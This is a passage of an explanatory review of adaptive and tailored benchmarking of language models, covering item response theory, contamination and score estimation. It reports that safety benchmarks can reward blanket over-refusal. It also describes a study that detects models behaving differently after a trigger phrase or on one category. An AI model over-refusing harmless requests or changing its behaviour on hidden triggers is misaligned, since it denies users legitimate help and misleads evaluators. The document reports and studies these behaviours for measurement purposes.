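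So tailoring mainly makes the measurement steadier. An evaluator could get most of the gain in validity by giving every model the same random items and scoring them by ability instead of accuracy, which would also keep the advantages of a shared set. The validity results come from only two pairs of benchmarks, because the other two benchmarks had no partner that tested the same skill.

Adaptive selection also avoided items with wrong answer keys. Strong models often "fail" such items, so the items separate strong from weak models poorly and get low discrimination values. On MMLU, random sets of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while adaptive sets of 100 contained 0.01. Sets made from a model's mistakes instead collect items with wrong keys.

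The ability scale can also show progress after accuracy has levelled off. In the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability kept rising.

### A larger bank of items

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, applied the approach to finished models. Their system, ATLAS, covers the same benchmarks except MMLU and draws on the answers of more than 3,000 models. It adds a third item property, *c*, for the chance that a weak model gets the item right anyway:

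*P*(θ) = *c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on one type of question. The test ends when the standard error falls below a chosen limit, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, it needed 41 items for its ability estimates to come within 0.157, on average, of those from the whole bank, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3.

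Models with identical accuracy received different ability scores, since ability also depends on which items a model gets right. When Li and colleagues ranked the models by ability instead of accuracy, between 23% and 31% of them moved more than ten places. Ten places is a small move among more than 3,000 models, though, and a change in rank doesn't show which order is better. Li and colleagues also found that rankings by ability changed less than rankings by accuracy from one part of a benchmark to another, which is stronger evidence for ranking by ability.

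### Safety tests and agents

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, most of which test whether a model responds safely to harmful requests. A safe answer counts as correct, so ability means how safely the model behaves. On five of the six, fewer than 80 adaptively chosen items were enough to rank ten held-out models much as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90.

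On one of those five, HarmBench, random selection did just as well. On the sixth, SafetyBench, adaptive selection had not reached 0.90 after 3,000 items, while random selection reached it with about 556. Only 29 models had answered SafetyBench, and the researchers held back ten for testing, so they had to estimate the properties of more than 11,000 items from 19 models. That may be why adaptive selection did badly.

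*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, from up to 192 models and eight benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks. Both studies suggest that adaptive selection helps most when the test is short.

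An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, so testing it takes longer than asking it questions. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of users. Its developers kept changing its models, prompts and tools, and repeatedly tested it on the same 519 questions. She and Lin estimated the questions' properties from 287 early test runs, then used 287 later runs to check how well a subset of the questions predicted the full score.

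The result depended on how many abilities the statistical model allowed. When the model used a single ability and treated all questions as equally discriminating, adaptive testing with 50 questions missed the full score by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for random questions. With 100 questions, both missed by about 2.9 points. A version with several abilities missed by 2.0 points with 100 questions and beat random selection at every test length.

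### Whole benchmarks on one scale

The same idea can connect entire benchmarks, which is useful because new models rarely take the tests that older ones took. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill only about a fifth of the possible table. They assumed that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. GPT-4, from March 2023, then has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from 2025, has 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande.

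The comparison links benchmarks through models that have taken several of them, so Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three or fewer. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same approach for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

This method uses average scores instead of answers to individual items, which makes it sensitive to how test makers group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though no model's answers would change.

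### One ability or several

*Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) lists three core assumptions of the two-parameter model. The chance of a right answer must rise with ability, a single ability must explain the answers, and the answers must be independent once ability is taken into account.

A single ability seems reasonable within some benchmarks but not across all of them. Hofmann and colleagues tried two to five abilities per benchmark and found no consistent improvement in fit. When they put all six benchmarks on one scale, the result was misleading for one of their test models, Amber-6.7B. The model became less truthful as it trained, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell, but its estimated ability on the common scale rose because the scale gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general upward trend.

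In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities across the eight safety benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark that penalises refusing harmless ones, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77. A single safety score can therefore rise because a model refuses more requests of all kinds.

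Ho and colleagues also found that some models specialise. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

An evaluator who assumes a benchmark measures one ability may not notice that it measures several. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that methods assuming a single ability can't detect whether MMLU combines separate skills. It is safer to fit a scale for each benchmark or skill and report the results separately.

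### Items that behave alike for every model

The common scale also requires measurement invariance, which means that an item is equally hard for all models of the same ability. *Position* (2025), a critique of using human tests on AI, treats invariance as necessary for valid comparisons between populations.

A model with uneven knowledge can break this condition. Suppose a model has an overall ability of 0 but performs like a model of ability +1 on history and −1 on chemistry. It answers 20 items of difficulty 0 with a discrimination of 1.5. If half are on each subject, its estimated ability will be about 0. If 15 are on chemistry and 5 on history, it will get about 34% right and receive an ability of about −0.4. An adaptive test that chooses items only by information can give two models different mixtures of subjects, and so favour one by accident. Designers of human exams deal with this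 by requiring every candidate's test to cover the same mix of topics.

Evaluators can check invariance by looking for differential item functioning. They match models from two groups on ability, then test whether one group still does better on a particular item. If it does, the item measures something besides the intended ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) set up such comparisons on HarmBench between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and between closed and open models.

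Translating an item can change its difficulty considerably. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared items in English with the same items in other languages, after aligning the scales. In MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, 48% of the items differed significantly in difficulty from the English version, as did 32% in MMLU. Across all items, the shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points on average for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty. An evaluator who scored a Swahili test with English difficulties would therefore have the wrong values for many items.

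### Answers that are not independent

If two items test almost the same fact, a model that gets one right will probably get the other right too. The second answer then adds little information, but the formula still counts both in full.

If 20 items each have an information of 0.56 and the answers are independent, the standard error is about 0.3. If the items instead form five groups of four and a model always gets a whole group right or wrong, the evaluator has only five independent pieces of evidence, and the standard error is 0.6. A test that assumes independence and stops at a chosen precision would then stop too early. Sets with several versions of each question, such as Humanity's First Exam and the questions from the SEA search, are especially prone to this problem.

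### Too few models, or models that are too weak

IRT comes from exams with thousands of test takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test takers and far more items, and that models' abilities may form clusters. These conditions can make standard estimates unreliable.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their models into two halves and fitting the items separately on each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. On the AdvBench benchmark, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%.

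Adaptive selection makes such errors worse. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so the test tends to select items with high estimated discrimination, including those whose estimates are high only by chance. This is another case of regression to the mean, here in the properties of the items.

Adaptive testing also works less well when the new model is stronger than all the models used for fitting. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items none of those models answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, although some may be much harder than others. An adaptive test of a stronger model soon reaches these items and can't rank them by difficulty. If the hardest items have a difficulty of 2 and the model's ability is 4, each item provides an information of only 0.10, and the evaluator again needs about 110 items for a standard error of 0.3. If the model gets every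 item right, the answers set only a lower limit on its ability.

Whole benchmarks have the same problem. Ho and colleagues think their scale somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on newer models and on model families they had left out of the fitting, and found that the item properties carried over reasonably well. The item difficulties estimated by She and Lin also carried over to five other families of agents, though only a fixed set of questions was tested. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the items regularly as new models appear. Leaked items are another reason to refit, since they become easier for models that have seen them.

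### Equal ability, different knowledge

An adaptive test selects items to match a model's overall ability, not its particular gaps. Suppose that 500 history items and 500 chemistry items all have a difficulty of 0. Model C gets all the history items right and all the chemistry items wrong, and model D does the reverse. Both get 500 right, so both have an ability of 0.

The formula gives both models a 50% chance on each of these items. But if C were tested again, it would get the same history questions right and the same chemistry questions wrong. The 50% is what an evaluator can predict from ability alone. That may be enough to rank C and D, but it gives almost no help to an evaluator who needs to choose a set of facts that C knows.

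Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found many such differences between real models. A 40-item test could not separate the models in 41 of 8,911 pairs on any of the eight benchmarks. The models in these pairs still had different results on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Most of these differences are unlikely to be random, because the researchers could use the same kind of difference to recognise individual models. They collected new answers to 500 items from 16 online services and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them. These items test refusals and truthfulness, so the result doesn't directly measure differences in factual knowledge.

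The pattern of a model's answers can also reveal that its ability estimate is misleading. A person-fit statistic compares the answers with those expected at the estimated ability and flags mismatches, such as passing hard items but failing easy ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible during a safety test, but only on one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the statistic caught 90% and 97% of these cases. It caught only 35% when the models were cautious on every item, because their answers then looked like those of an ordinary model with a higher ability.

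An adaptive test is particularly bad at finding a strong model's failures on easy questions. For a model of ability 2, an item of difficulty −2 with a discrimination of 1.5 provides about a hundredth of the information of a well-matched item, so the test will almost never include it. Yet Humanity's First Exam found that leading models do fail such questions.

Measuring several abilities gives a rough profile, such as strong in coding and weak in vision, but doesn't show which individual facts the model knows. Trivia questions lack the prerequisites that let ALEKS skip most of its questions, so an evaluator has to ask about each fact.

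Some researchers who built adaptive tests see a place for shared question sets, even for comparing models. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend a fixed selection of informative items when comparability and simplicity matter most. Ling and colleagues warn that results are harder to compare directly and reproduce when models take different paths through a test, and they advise evaluators to keep complete logs. She and Lin got their most accurate scores from adaptive testing that measured several abilities, but they chose fixed sets of 100 to 400 questions for daily use. Their system could run these in parallel, and the developers could see which answers had changed between versions of the agent.

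## Contamination and the reuse of questions

Another argument for tailoring is that it protects a test from contamination, because a developer can't train a model on a test set that an evaluator puts together after the model is finished. But if the evaluator draws the items from a pool that has been public for years, the developer could already have trained the model on them. How well a tailored set resists contamination depends on the selection rule.

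### Leaked items in a known set

Suppose a pool of 1,000 items includes 100 that were in a model's training data together with their answers. The model gets all 100 right, along with 40% of the other 900. An evaluator who keeps only the items the model answered correctly has 460 items, and 22% of them are leaked, compared with 10% of the pool. A set made from the model's mistakes contains none of the leaked items.

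If *c* is the leaked share of the pool and *k* is the share of the other items that the model knows, the leaked share of the known set is

*c* ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *k*)

The less a model knows, the larger the share of leaked questions in its known set. If *k* were 10% instead of 40%, leaks would make up 53% of the set. Asking each question many times doesn't filter them out, because the model can repeat a memorised answer every time. Selecting questions the model knows therefore concentrates old leaks, although selecting questions it gets wrong removes them.

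Contamination hardly matters for plain facts. A model that learned from a leaked quiz that the capital of Bhutan is Thimphu still knows it, so an evaluator can use the question to test whether the model abandons that fact under pressure. The exception is a model that has learned the answer only as the ending of one particular question. Rewording the question, or reversing it as Calderon and colleagues did, can expose this.

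Leaks matter much more for reasoning and code, where a right answer is supposed to show that the model can work out a solution. Suppose an evaluator picks mathematics problems that a model can solve, then adds irrelevant sentences to test whether it still solves them. If the model has memorised the answers, it may still answer correctly and look like a robust reasoner.

### How leaked items behave

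*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of contamination by checking whether test items appear online. It searches Google for a multiple-choice question and its answer, and GPT-5 judges whether any result contains the item exactly or almost exactly. A page that only states the fact doesn't count, so the tool can distinguish leaked questions from ordinary sources of a fact. Selecting questions by what a model knows can't make that distinction.

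The tool agreed with human annotators on only 71% of 229 items, mainly because it missed items that people could find. When it flagged an item, it was right 86% of the time. In samples from 12 benchmarks, it found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions and 45% of the MMLU questions online, but almost none from HellaSwag. Questions from student exams were online more often than others, and many of the exam questions were on flashcard and tutoring sites.

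Balepur and colleagues then gave the items to ten models and fitted an item response theory model to the answers. The items found online were easier, with an average difficulty of −0.31, compared with −0.11 for the others. At a typical discrimination of 1.3, that difference would raise a model's chance of a right answer from 50% to about 56%.

However, the online items were easier in only four of the 12 benchmarks, and in two of those four hardly any items were online. The other two were MMLU and the science test ARC, which together supplied most of the online items. The gap in MMLU was large. Its online items had a difficulty of −0.42, compared with −0.06 for the rest, and the models got 85% of the online items right and 75% of the rest. In TruthfulQA, the online items were slightly harder than the others.

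Even the MMLU gap doesn't prove that the models had memorised anything. An item may be on a flashcard site because it covers standard material, and it would then be easier for any model, including one that had never seen it.

Balepur and colleagues write that online items also separate strong models from weak ones less well, but in their results the average discrimination is higher for online items (1.32) than for the rest (1.27). The difference is small, and ten models are too few to estimate item properties reliably. Still, these averages give no reason to expect an adaptive test to avoid leaked items as it avoids mislabelled ones.

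Removing the online items left the ranking of the ten models unchanged, as did removing the same number of items at random. All ten probably learned from mostly the same web pages, so any leaks would have raised all their scores. Leaks are more likely to distort a ranking when only some of the models have seen the items.

### Items newer than the model

An evaluator can avoid questions that leaked into a model's training data by testing each model only on items published after its training cutoff. This tailors the set to the model by date, without using its answers, so the set doesn't favour or penalise the model's particular gaps. The method suits skills such as programming, where a new problem can test an ability the model already has, but it can't test recall.

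LiveCodeBench applies this method to programming, as Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) describe in *LiveCodeBench*:

1. Collect problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, three websites that hold programming contests, and record the date of each contest.
2. Find the model's training cutoff. If the developer hasn't published one, use the release date.
3. Score the model only on problems from after that date. The model writes ten programs for each problem, and a program counts as correct if it passes every test. There are about 18 tests per problem.

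Jain and colleagues also tested models on problems from before the models' cutoffs. A 33-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek, released just after August 2023, did much worse on LeetCode problems published after that month. GPT-4o's scores fell around its stated cutoff of November 2023. An earlier version of the study, Jain, Han and colleagues' *LiveCodeBench* (2024), reports that DeepSeek's base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

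Harder problems probably did not cause the falls, because they should have lowered every model's scores at about the same time, and several models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, showed no sharp change. In the 2024 version, the websites themselves rated 24% of all problems as hard, and 25% of those from September 2023 onwards. The falls were mostly limited to LeetCode problems, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level. That pattern suggests that LeetCode problems were in the training data, and DeepSeek's own researchers acknowledged the possibility.

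The smaller drops in score are weaker evidence because a two-month window contains only about 40 LeetCode problems. With that few, a score near 50% could easily vary by 8 points by chance.

Selecting problems by a model's training cutoff gives different models different test sets. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, an encyclopedia article, the latest public release contains 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. The table shows how many problems are left for models with different cutoffs, calculated from the sizes of earlier releases. The last column shows how much chance affects a score of 80%.

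| Training data ends with | Newer problems left | Standard error of an 80% score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 655 | 1.6 points |
| July 2024 | 443 | 1.9 points |
| September 2024 | 342 | 2.2 points |
| January 2025 | 175 | 3.0 points |
| April 2025 | 0 | – |

To compare models, the evaluator can use only problems newer than the latest cutoff among them, but each added model with a later cutoff shrinks the set for all the others. Jain and colleagues made their main comparisons on problems from September 2023 onwards because of the DeepSeek models. That window still included about two months of problems from before GPT-4o's stated cutoff.

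A LiveCodeBench score means little without the dates of the problems used. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* reports that further training raised a Qwen model's score from 60.79% to 67.87% on problems from August 2024 to the start of May 2025. These two scores are comparable because they come from the same period. A score from another period could differ because the problems were easier or harder.

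### Wrong or missing cutoffs

The method also depends on knowing the training cutoff. According to systems-analysis.ru, a developer may state a date that covers only the first stage of training and use newer data in later stages. Some developers give no precise date. Some problems may also circulate before the recorded contest date.

A model's stated cutoff can be hard to check. Claude 3's was August 2023, and the 2024 version of the study found no sharp change in its scores. The 2025 version reports a fall, but dates it to April 2024 in one place and April 2023 in another. The earlier date can't be right, because the problems begin in May 2023. If the scores held up until April 2024, the model may have trained on material from after its stated cutoff. The later problems may also have been harder, or the fall may be due to chance.

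If the stated cutoff is too early, leaked items enter the test, whereas a cutoff that is too late only loses the evaluator some usable items. The release date is therefore the safer choice when there is doubt, provided that the developer doesn't later update the model under the same name.

The date rule also works only if new problems keep being added. As of July 2026, systems-analysis.ru found no LiveCodeBench release with problems from after April 2025. If a model was trained on later data, the rule leaves no problems to test it on, and any score comes from problems it may have seen. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) reports a top score of 90.52%, by Claude Fable 5.1. The company considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Models have become much better at programming since GPT-4o, which scored 43% in the same listing, but these scores can't show how much of the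 rise came from exposure to the problems. Related projects continue the approach with other contests. One is Zheng, Cheng and colleagues' *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), which draws on programming olympiads.

### Questions written afresh

Instead of waiting for new items, an evaluator can have a program write them. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, do this for a test called PreciseWikiQA, which gets 5,000 new questions for each run:

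1. Start with 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages. Sort them into ten levels by how central each page is in the network of links between pages. This is a rough guide to how often its subject appears in training data.
2. Draw 500 pages at random from each level, and choose one section from each page.
3. Have Llama-3.1-70B write a short factual question about the section.
4. In a separate step, have the same model answer the question from the section. If the section doesn't contain the answer, write another question. Also filter out questions whose answers are longer than ten words.

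Taking the same number of pages from each level keeps the difficulty similar from one set to the next. Bang and colleagues ran the test three times on 13 models. The average standard deviation between runs was 0.56 percentage points for the share of correct answers, 0.64 for refusals, and 1.01 for wrong answers among the questions a model attempted.

Chance alone would produce about this much variation. If a model can answer 25% of such questions, its scores on random sets of 5,000 should have a standard deviation of

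√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

The scores are stable largely because the sets are big. With 200 questions, the scores would vary by about 3 points. Even the large sets can't reliably rank models whose scores are very close. GPT-4o's 52.6% is clearly better than Llama-3.3-70B's 39.8%, but Gemma-2-9B (18.5%) and Qwen2.5-14B (18.4%) could easily switch places in another run.

PreciseWikiQA has new questions about old facts. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia because they assume that most advanced models have trained on it, and they want to test whether a model can reproduce its training data. A developer could still raise the score by training the model more thoroughly on Wikipedia, but that would also increase the model's knowledge. In a test of reasoning or code, rewording old problems would not be enough, because a model could still recall their solutions.

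Generated questions have their own faults. Human annotators checked 250 of the generated answers and found 97.2% correct, so a few questions in every hundred are graded against a wrong answer. The model that writes the questions can also affect the results. In another *HalluLens* test, which checks whether models recognise that a shop, event or product doesn't exist, Mistral-Nemo accepted fewer invented names as real when it had invented them itself. Bang and colleagues therefore had three models from different companies take turns, with two inventing names and the third combining them. PreciseWikiQA still relies on one Llama model to write the questions, answer them and grade the responses.

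*HalluLens* writes new questions without using a model's answers to choose them, so its sets aren't tailored. Song and colleagues' SEA search also writes new questions, but tailors them to the model. Both methods protect against old leaks because their questions are new. A shared set can have the same protection if the evaluator writes it just before testing and gives it to all the models at once.

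### Items that an adaptive test uses too often

Tailoring can also cause new leaks if an evaluator keeps drawing on the same pool of questions. Every adaptive test starts from the same estimate of ability, so unless the evaluator prevents it, every model gets the same first question, one of two second questions and one of at most four third questions.

Programmes that test people had this problem too when they moved to computers. In 1994, employees of Kaplan, a test-preparation company, took the computer-adaptive version of the GRE, an admission test for US graduate schools, and memorised many of its questions. ETS, which owns the test, temporarily cut back the computer version.

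Answering questions doesn't change a language model's parameters, so the model doesn't learn the questions from being tested. But an evaluator who tests a commercial model usually sends the questions to the developer's servers. The developer could keep them and use them in later training, either deliberately or along with other user data.

A few leaked items can badly distort scores if the test uses them often. Suppose a test consists of 20 items of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5. A model of ability 0 should get ten right. If it has memorised four of the items, it will get those four and about half of the other 16, or 12 in total. Its estimated ability rises to 0.27, which is almost one standard error for such a test. If the 20 items were instead drawn at random from a bank of 1,000, only about one test in 13 would include any of those four.

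Test designers limit exposure, the share of tests in which an item appears. The exposure rates of all the items add up to the length of the test, so if a test has 50 items and no item may appear in more than 20% of tests, the evaluator needs at least 50 ÷ 0.2 = 250 items in use. Designers can also choose at random among several informative items, as ATLAS does, though this makes the test slightly less informative. With five candidates for the first item, each appears first in about a fifth of tests.

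Evaluators should also watch for questions that newer models get right much more often than their ability predicts. These questions may have leaked, and evaluators can retire them. If evaluators keep part of the question bank unused, they can replace retired questions and check suspicious scores.

### Training on the errors found

A developer who finds a model's errors will often want to train the model to correct them. This can fix real faults, but the questions that exposed the errors no longer work as a test. Suppose a search finds 300 questions that the model gets wrong, and the developer trains it on the right answers. If the new model gets all 300 right, the developer knows only that it has learned those answers. Its error rate on the subject as a whole may hardly have changed.

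To learn more, the developer has to hold out part of the list before training. The split should keep all questions about the same fact together. If each question has five versions and the developer randomly assigns each version to one of two halves, about 94% of the held-out questions will have another version in the training half.

Held-out items can show whether training improved a general skill, but they may not show that a model has learned separate facts. If a model is bad at counting objects, training on half of the examples may teach it to count, and its score on the other half should rise. Learning the dates of some Italian operas won't teach it the dates of others, so its score on the held-out operas may stay low even though it has learned every date in the training half. The old model should also retake the held-out items, as with any set made from errors.

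The developer should also hold out items that the model already knew. Kaplan and colleagues found that learning new facts can make a model less accurate on those items, and a list of errors can't reveal that damage.

After each round of training, the developer needs to rebuild the tailored sets, because the old ones reflect what the model knew before that round. The developer should first remove the items used in training from the pool. The new model will probably answer those items correctly because it trained on them, so they would otherwise contaminate its known set.

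Rebuilt error sets don't measure progress, since each contains only what the latest model got wrong. The developer needs a separate private set for that, one that stays the same and that nobody trains on. Even this set becomes less reliable with heavy use. If a developer tries many versions of a model and always keeps the one with the best score, some of the gain will come from versions that happened to suit those items.

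## What tailoring costs and what it saves

Tailoring can greatly increase or reduce the number of questions an evaluation needs. To find out which facts a model knows, an evaluator has to ask about each candidate fact several times. But a few dozen well-chosen questions may be enough to estimate the model's score on a benchmark.

### The cost of mapping knowledge

Applying the six-answer rule to 30,000 questions takes 180,000 answers from each model. Simhi and colleagues did this for two question collections, for a total of 360,000 answers per model. At SliCK's 170 answers per question, 30,000 questions would take 5.1 million. The evaluator has to collect all these answers before running the intended test, such as whether a misleading prompt makes the model contradict what it knows. Each new version of the model requires a new set of answers.

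An evaluator who needs only known items can collect the greedy answers first and drop every question the model gets wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 7,356 unknown TriviaQA questions would then take one answer each instead of six, which saves at least 20% of the 180,000 answers. On Natural Questions, where a larger share of the questions were unknown, the saving is at least 41%.

Using a smaller pool saves more. Llama knew about 53% of the TriviaQA questions, so a pool of roughly 1,900 would yield 1,000 questions it knew. But an evaluator who wants errors that the model makes despite knowing the answer needs a large pool, because these errors are rare. At Llama's error rate in the Truthful setting, 1,000 known questions would yield about 53 such errors.

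Short answers cost little, even in large numbers. At the per-answer prices in Song and colleagues' SEA search, 180,000 answers would cost about $11 from DeepSeek-V3 and $435 from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length.

Time is also a problem for agents. The data-analysis agent that She and Lin studied needs about three hours to answer its 519 benchmark questions. Six attempts at each question would take 18 hours, and at the same speed, six attempts at each of 30,000 questions would take about 43 days. The study covers 574 runs of this benchmark in 52 days, or about 11 a day, so the agent's developers could not have made a new map for every run.

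A developer might save time by reusing results from earlier versions. She and Lin tried this by skipping questions that the agent had nearly always passed, or nearly always failed, during the previous week, and filling in the usual result. When they ran 69% of the questions and filled in the rest, the estimated score was off by 1.54 percentage points on average. An estimate from a random 67% of the questions, with nothing filled in, was off by only 0.93 points. This is probably partly because a question that the agent passes nine times out of ten is recorded as a certain pass. Reusing results was better than random sampling for ranking the runs, but a knowledge map has to be right about individual questions.

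### How TailoredBench estimates a score

Full benchmarks can be expensive. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, cite a cost of more than $1,700 for testing one model of about 10 billion parameters on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Their method, TailoredBench, estimates a model's score on a single benchmark from 20 to 40 items. It needs a record of which items earlier models got right, and it has four steps:

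1. *Choose a probe.* Describe each item by the earlier models' results on it, and sort items with similar results into ten groups. The most central item of each group goes into the probe, which every new model answers.
2. *Find similar models.* Compare the new model's results on the ten probe items with those of the earlier models, and keep the closest matches. The number kept is the same for every new model, for example 40 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.
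3. *Build a subset for this model.* Group the whole benchmark again, using only the similar models' results. The ten probe items stay as the centres of ten groups, and 10 to 30 further items become the centres of new ones. The new model answers these as well.
4. *Estimate the rest.* Predict the new model's result on each untested item from its result on the centre of that item's group. Adjust the prediction for how much harder or easier the item was for the similar models, then average over the whole benchmark.

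The adjustment in the last step is

estimate = (*r* + 0.5) × (*s*′ + 0.5) ÷ (*s* + 0.5) − 0.5

where *r* is 1 if the new model got the central item right and 0 if not, *s* is the share of similar models that got the central item right, and *s*′ is the share that got the untested item right. Suppose that 80% of the similar models got the central item right and 60% got the untested one right. If the new model got the central item right, the estimate for the untested item is 0.77. If it got the central item wrong, the estimate is −0.08. No model can get less than nothing right on an item, so these estimates make sense only as parts of an average.

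Yuan and colleagues tested TailoredBench on five benchmarks with more than 300 models. They compared it with the average on a random sample and with two other methods, Anchor Points and gp-IRT. Anchor Points gives every model the same representative items, and gp-IRT combines representative items with item response theory. TailoredBench's average error was 31.4% lower than that of the best of the three in each setting.

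The table shows the average error in percentage points with 30 items. The last column is a rough calculation based on the rule that a random sample has to be four times as large to halve its error.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Random sample | Best of the three | TailoredBench | Random items needed to match TailoredBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 170 |
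| HellaSwag | 6,000 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 400 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 75 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 200 |
| POPE (questions about images) | 5,127 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 70 |

The gain varied widely between benchmarks. Averaged across test-set sizes, it was about 59% on HellaSwag and 5% on POPE, where Anchor Points was slightly more accurate with 40 items. The gain also shrank as the number of items grew. With 150 items on HellaSwag, the tailored method and gp-IRT were both off by 1.2 points.

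TailoredBench estimates the score the model would get on the full shared benchmark. Every estimate refers to the same full set, so models that answered different items can still be compared. That set's faults, including leaked items and wrong answer keys, also affect the estimates. Adaptive testing can similarly reduce the number of items needed, and Hofmann and colleagues report that Fluid Benchmarking gave better results on MMLU with fifty times fewer items.

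### Models stronger than the earlier ones

Yuan and colleagues divided their models into "earlier" and "new" at random, so the new ones were no stronger on average than the earlier ones. But evaluators often want to test a model that is better than all the earlier ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods in both situations, including Anchor Points and gp-IRT but not TailoredBench.

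The comparison covered 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models, and allowed every method 50 items per new model. In the first test, a random three-quarters of the models served as the earlier models and the rest as the new ones. In the second, the weaker half served as the earlier models and the strongest 30% as the new ones. Each test was repeated 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

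| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The second method draws 50 items at random and then uses a regression, a formula fitted to the earlier models, to predict the full score from the results on those items. When the new models were similar to the earlier ones, this beat most methods that select items carefully. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the best lowered the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. So for similar models, predicting the full score well mattered more than choosing the items.

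With stronger models, the same regression was off by almost three times as much as the plain average. A formula fitted to weak models can fail for strong ones, whereas a plain average doesn't depend on earlier models at all. Only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which also uses a random sample, still beat the plain average overall. It predicts the new model's result on every item from the earlier models' results, then uses the predictions only to correct the sample:

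estimate = sample score + share of items untested × (average prediction for untested items − average prediction for tested items)

Suppose a model is tested on 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items and gets 60% right. If the average prediction is 60% for the tested items and 63% for the untested ones, the tested items were probably a little harder than the rest. The estimate then rises to 60 + 0.95 × 3 = 62.9%, where 0.95 is the untested share of the benchmark. If the predictions are worthless, the correction averages roughly zero and the method does about as well as the plain average. For stronger models, AIPW reduced the error by 13% with 50 items and by 2% with 200.

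Asking more random questions is a simple alternative. For the stronger models, a plain average of 100 random questions was off by 3.1 points, a smaller error than any method had with 50. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt write that doubling the random sample also beats every method when the models are similar, but their averages don't support this. For similar models, 100 random questions were off by 3.3 points, while the best method was off by 2.7 with 50.

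Later work found that item selection can help more than these results suggest, though again mainly for similar models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose items that are informative about the full score but overlap little with each other, and use a regression that also accounts for pairs of items. On benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, this beat regression on random samples when there were 30 or more earlier models. For more powerful models, they too found the AIPW approach best. They advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the earlier ones, because such a model may pass or fail every item in the subset.

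TailoredBench may have the same problem, since it relies on finding earlier models that resemble the new one. Yuan and colleagues tested it on GSM8K using only Llama models as the new ones. Its error was 2.2 points when the records included other Llama models and 3.1 when they didn't. It still beat Anchor Points and gp-IRT in both cases. But leaving out a model family is a milder test than using a new model stronger than all the earlier ones.

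### Benchmarks with few past results

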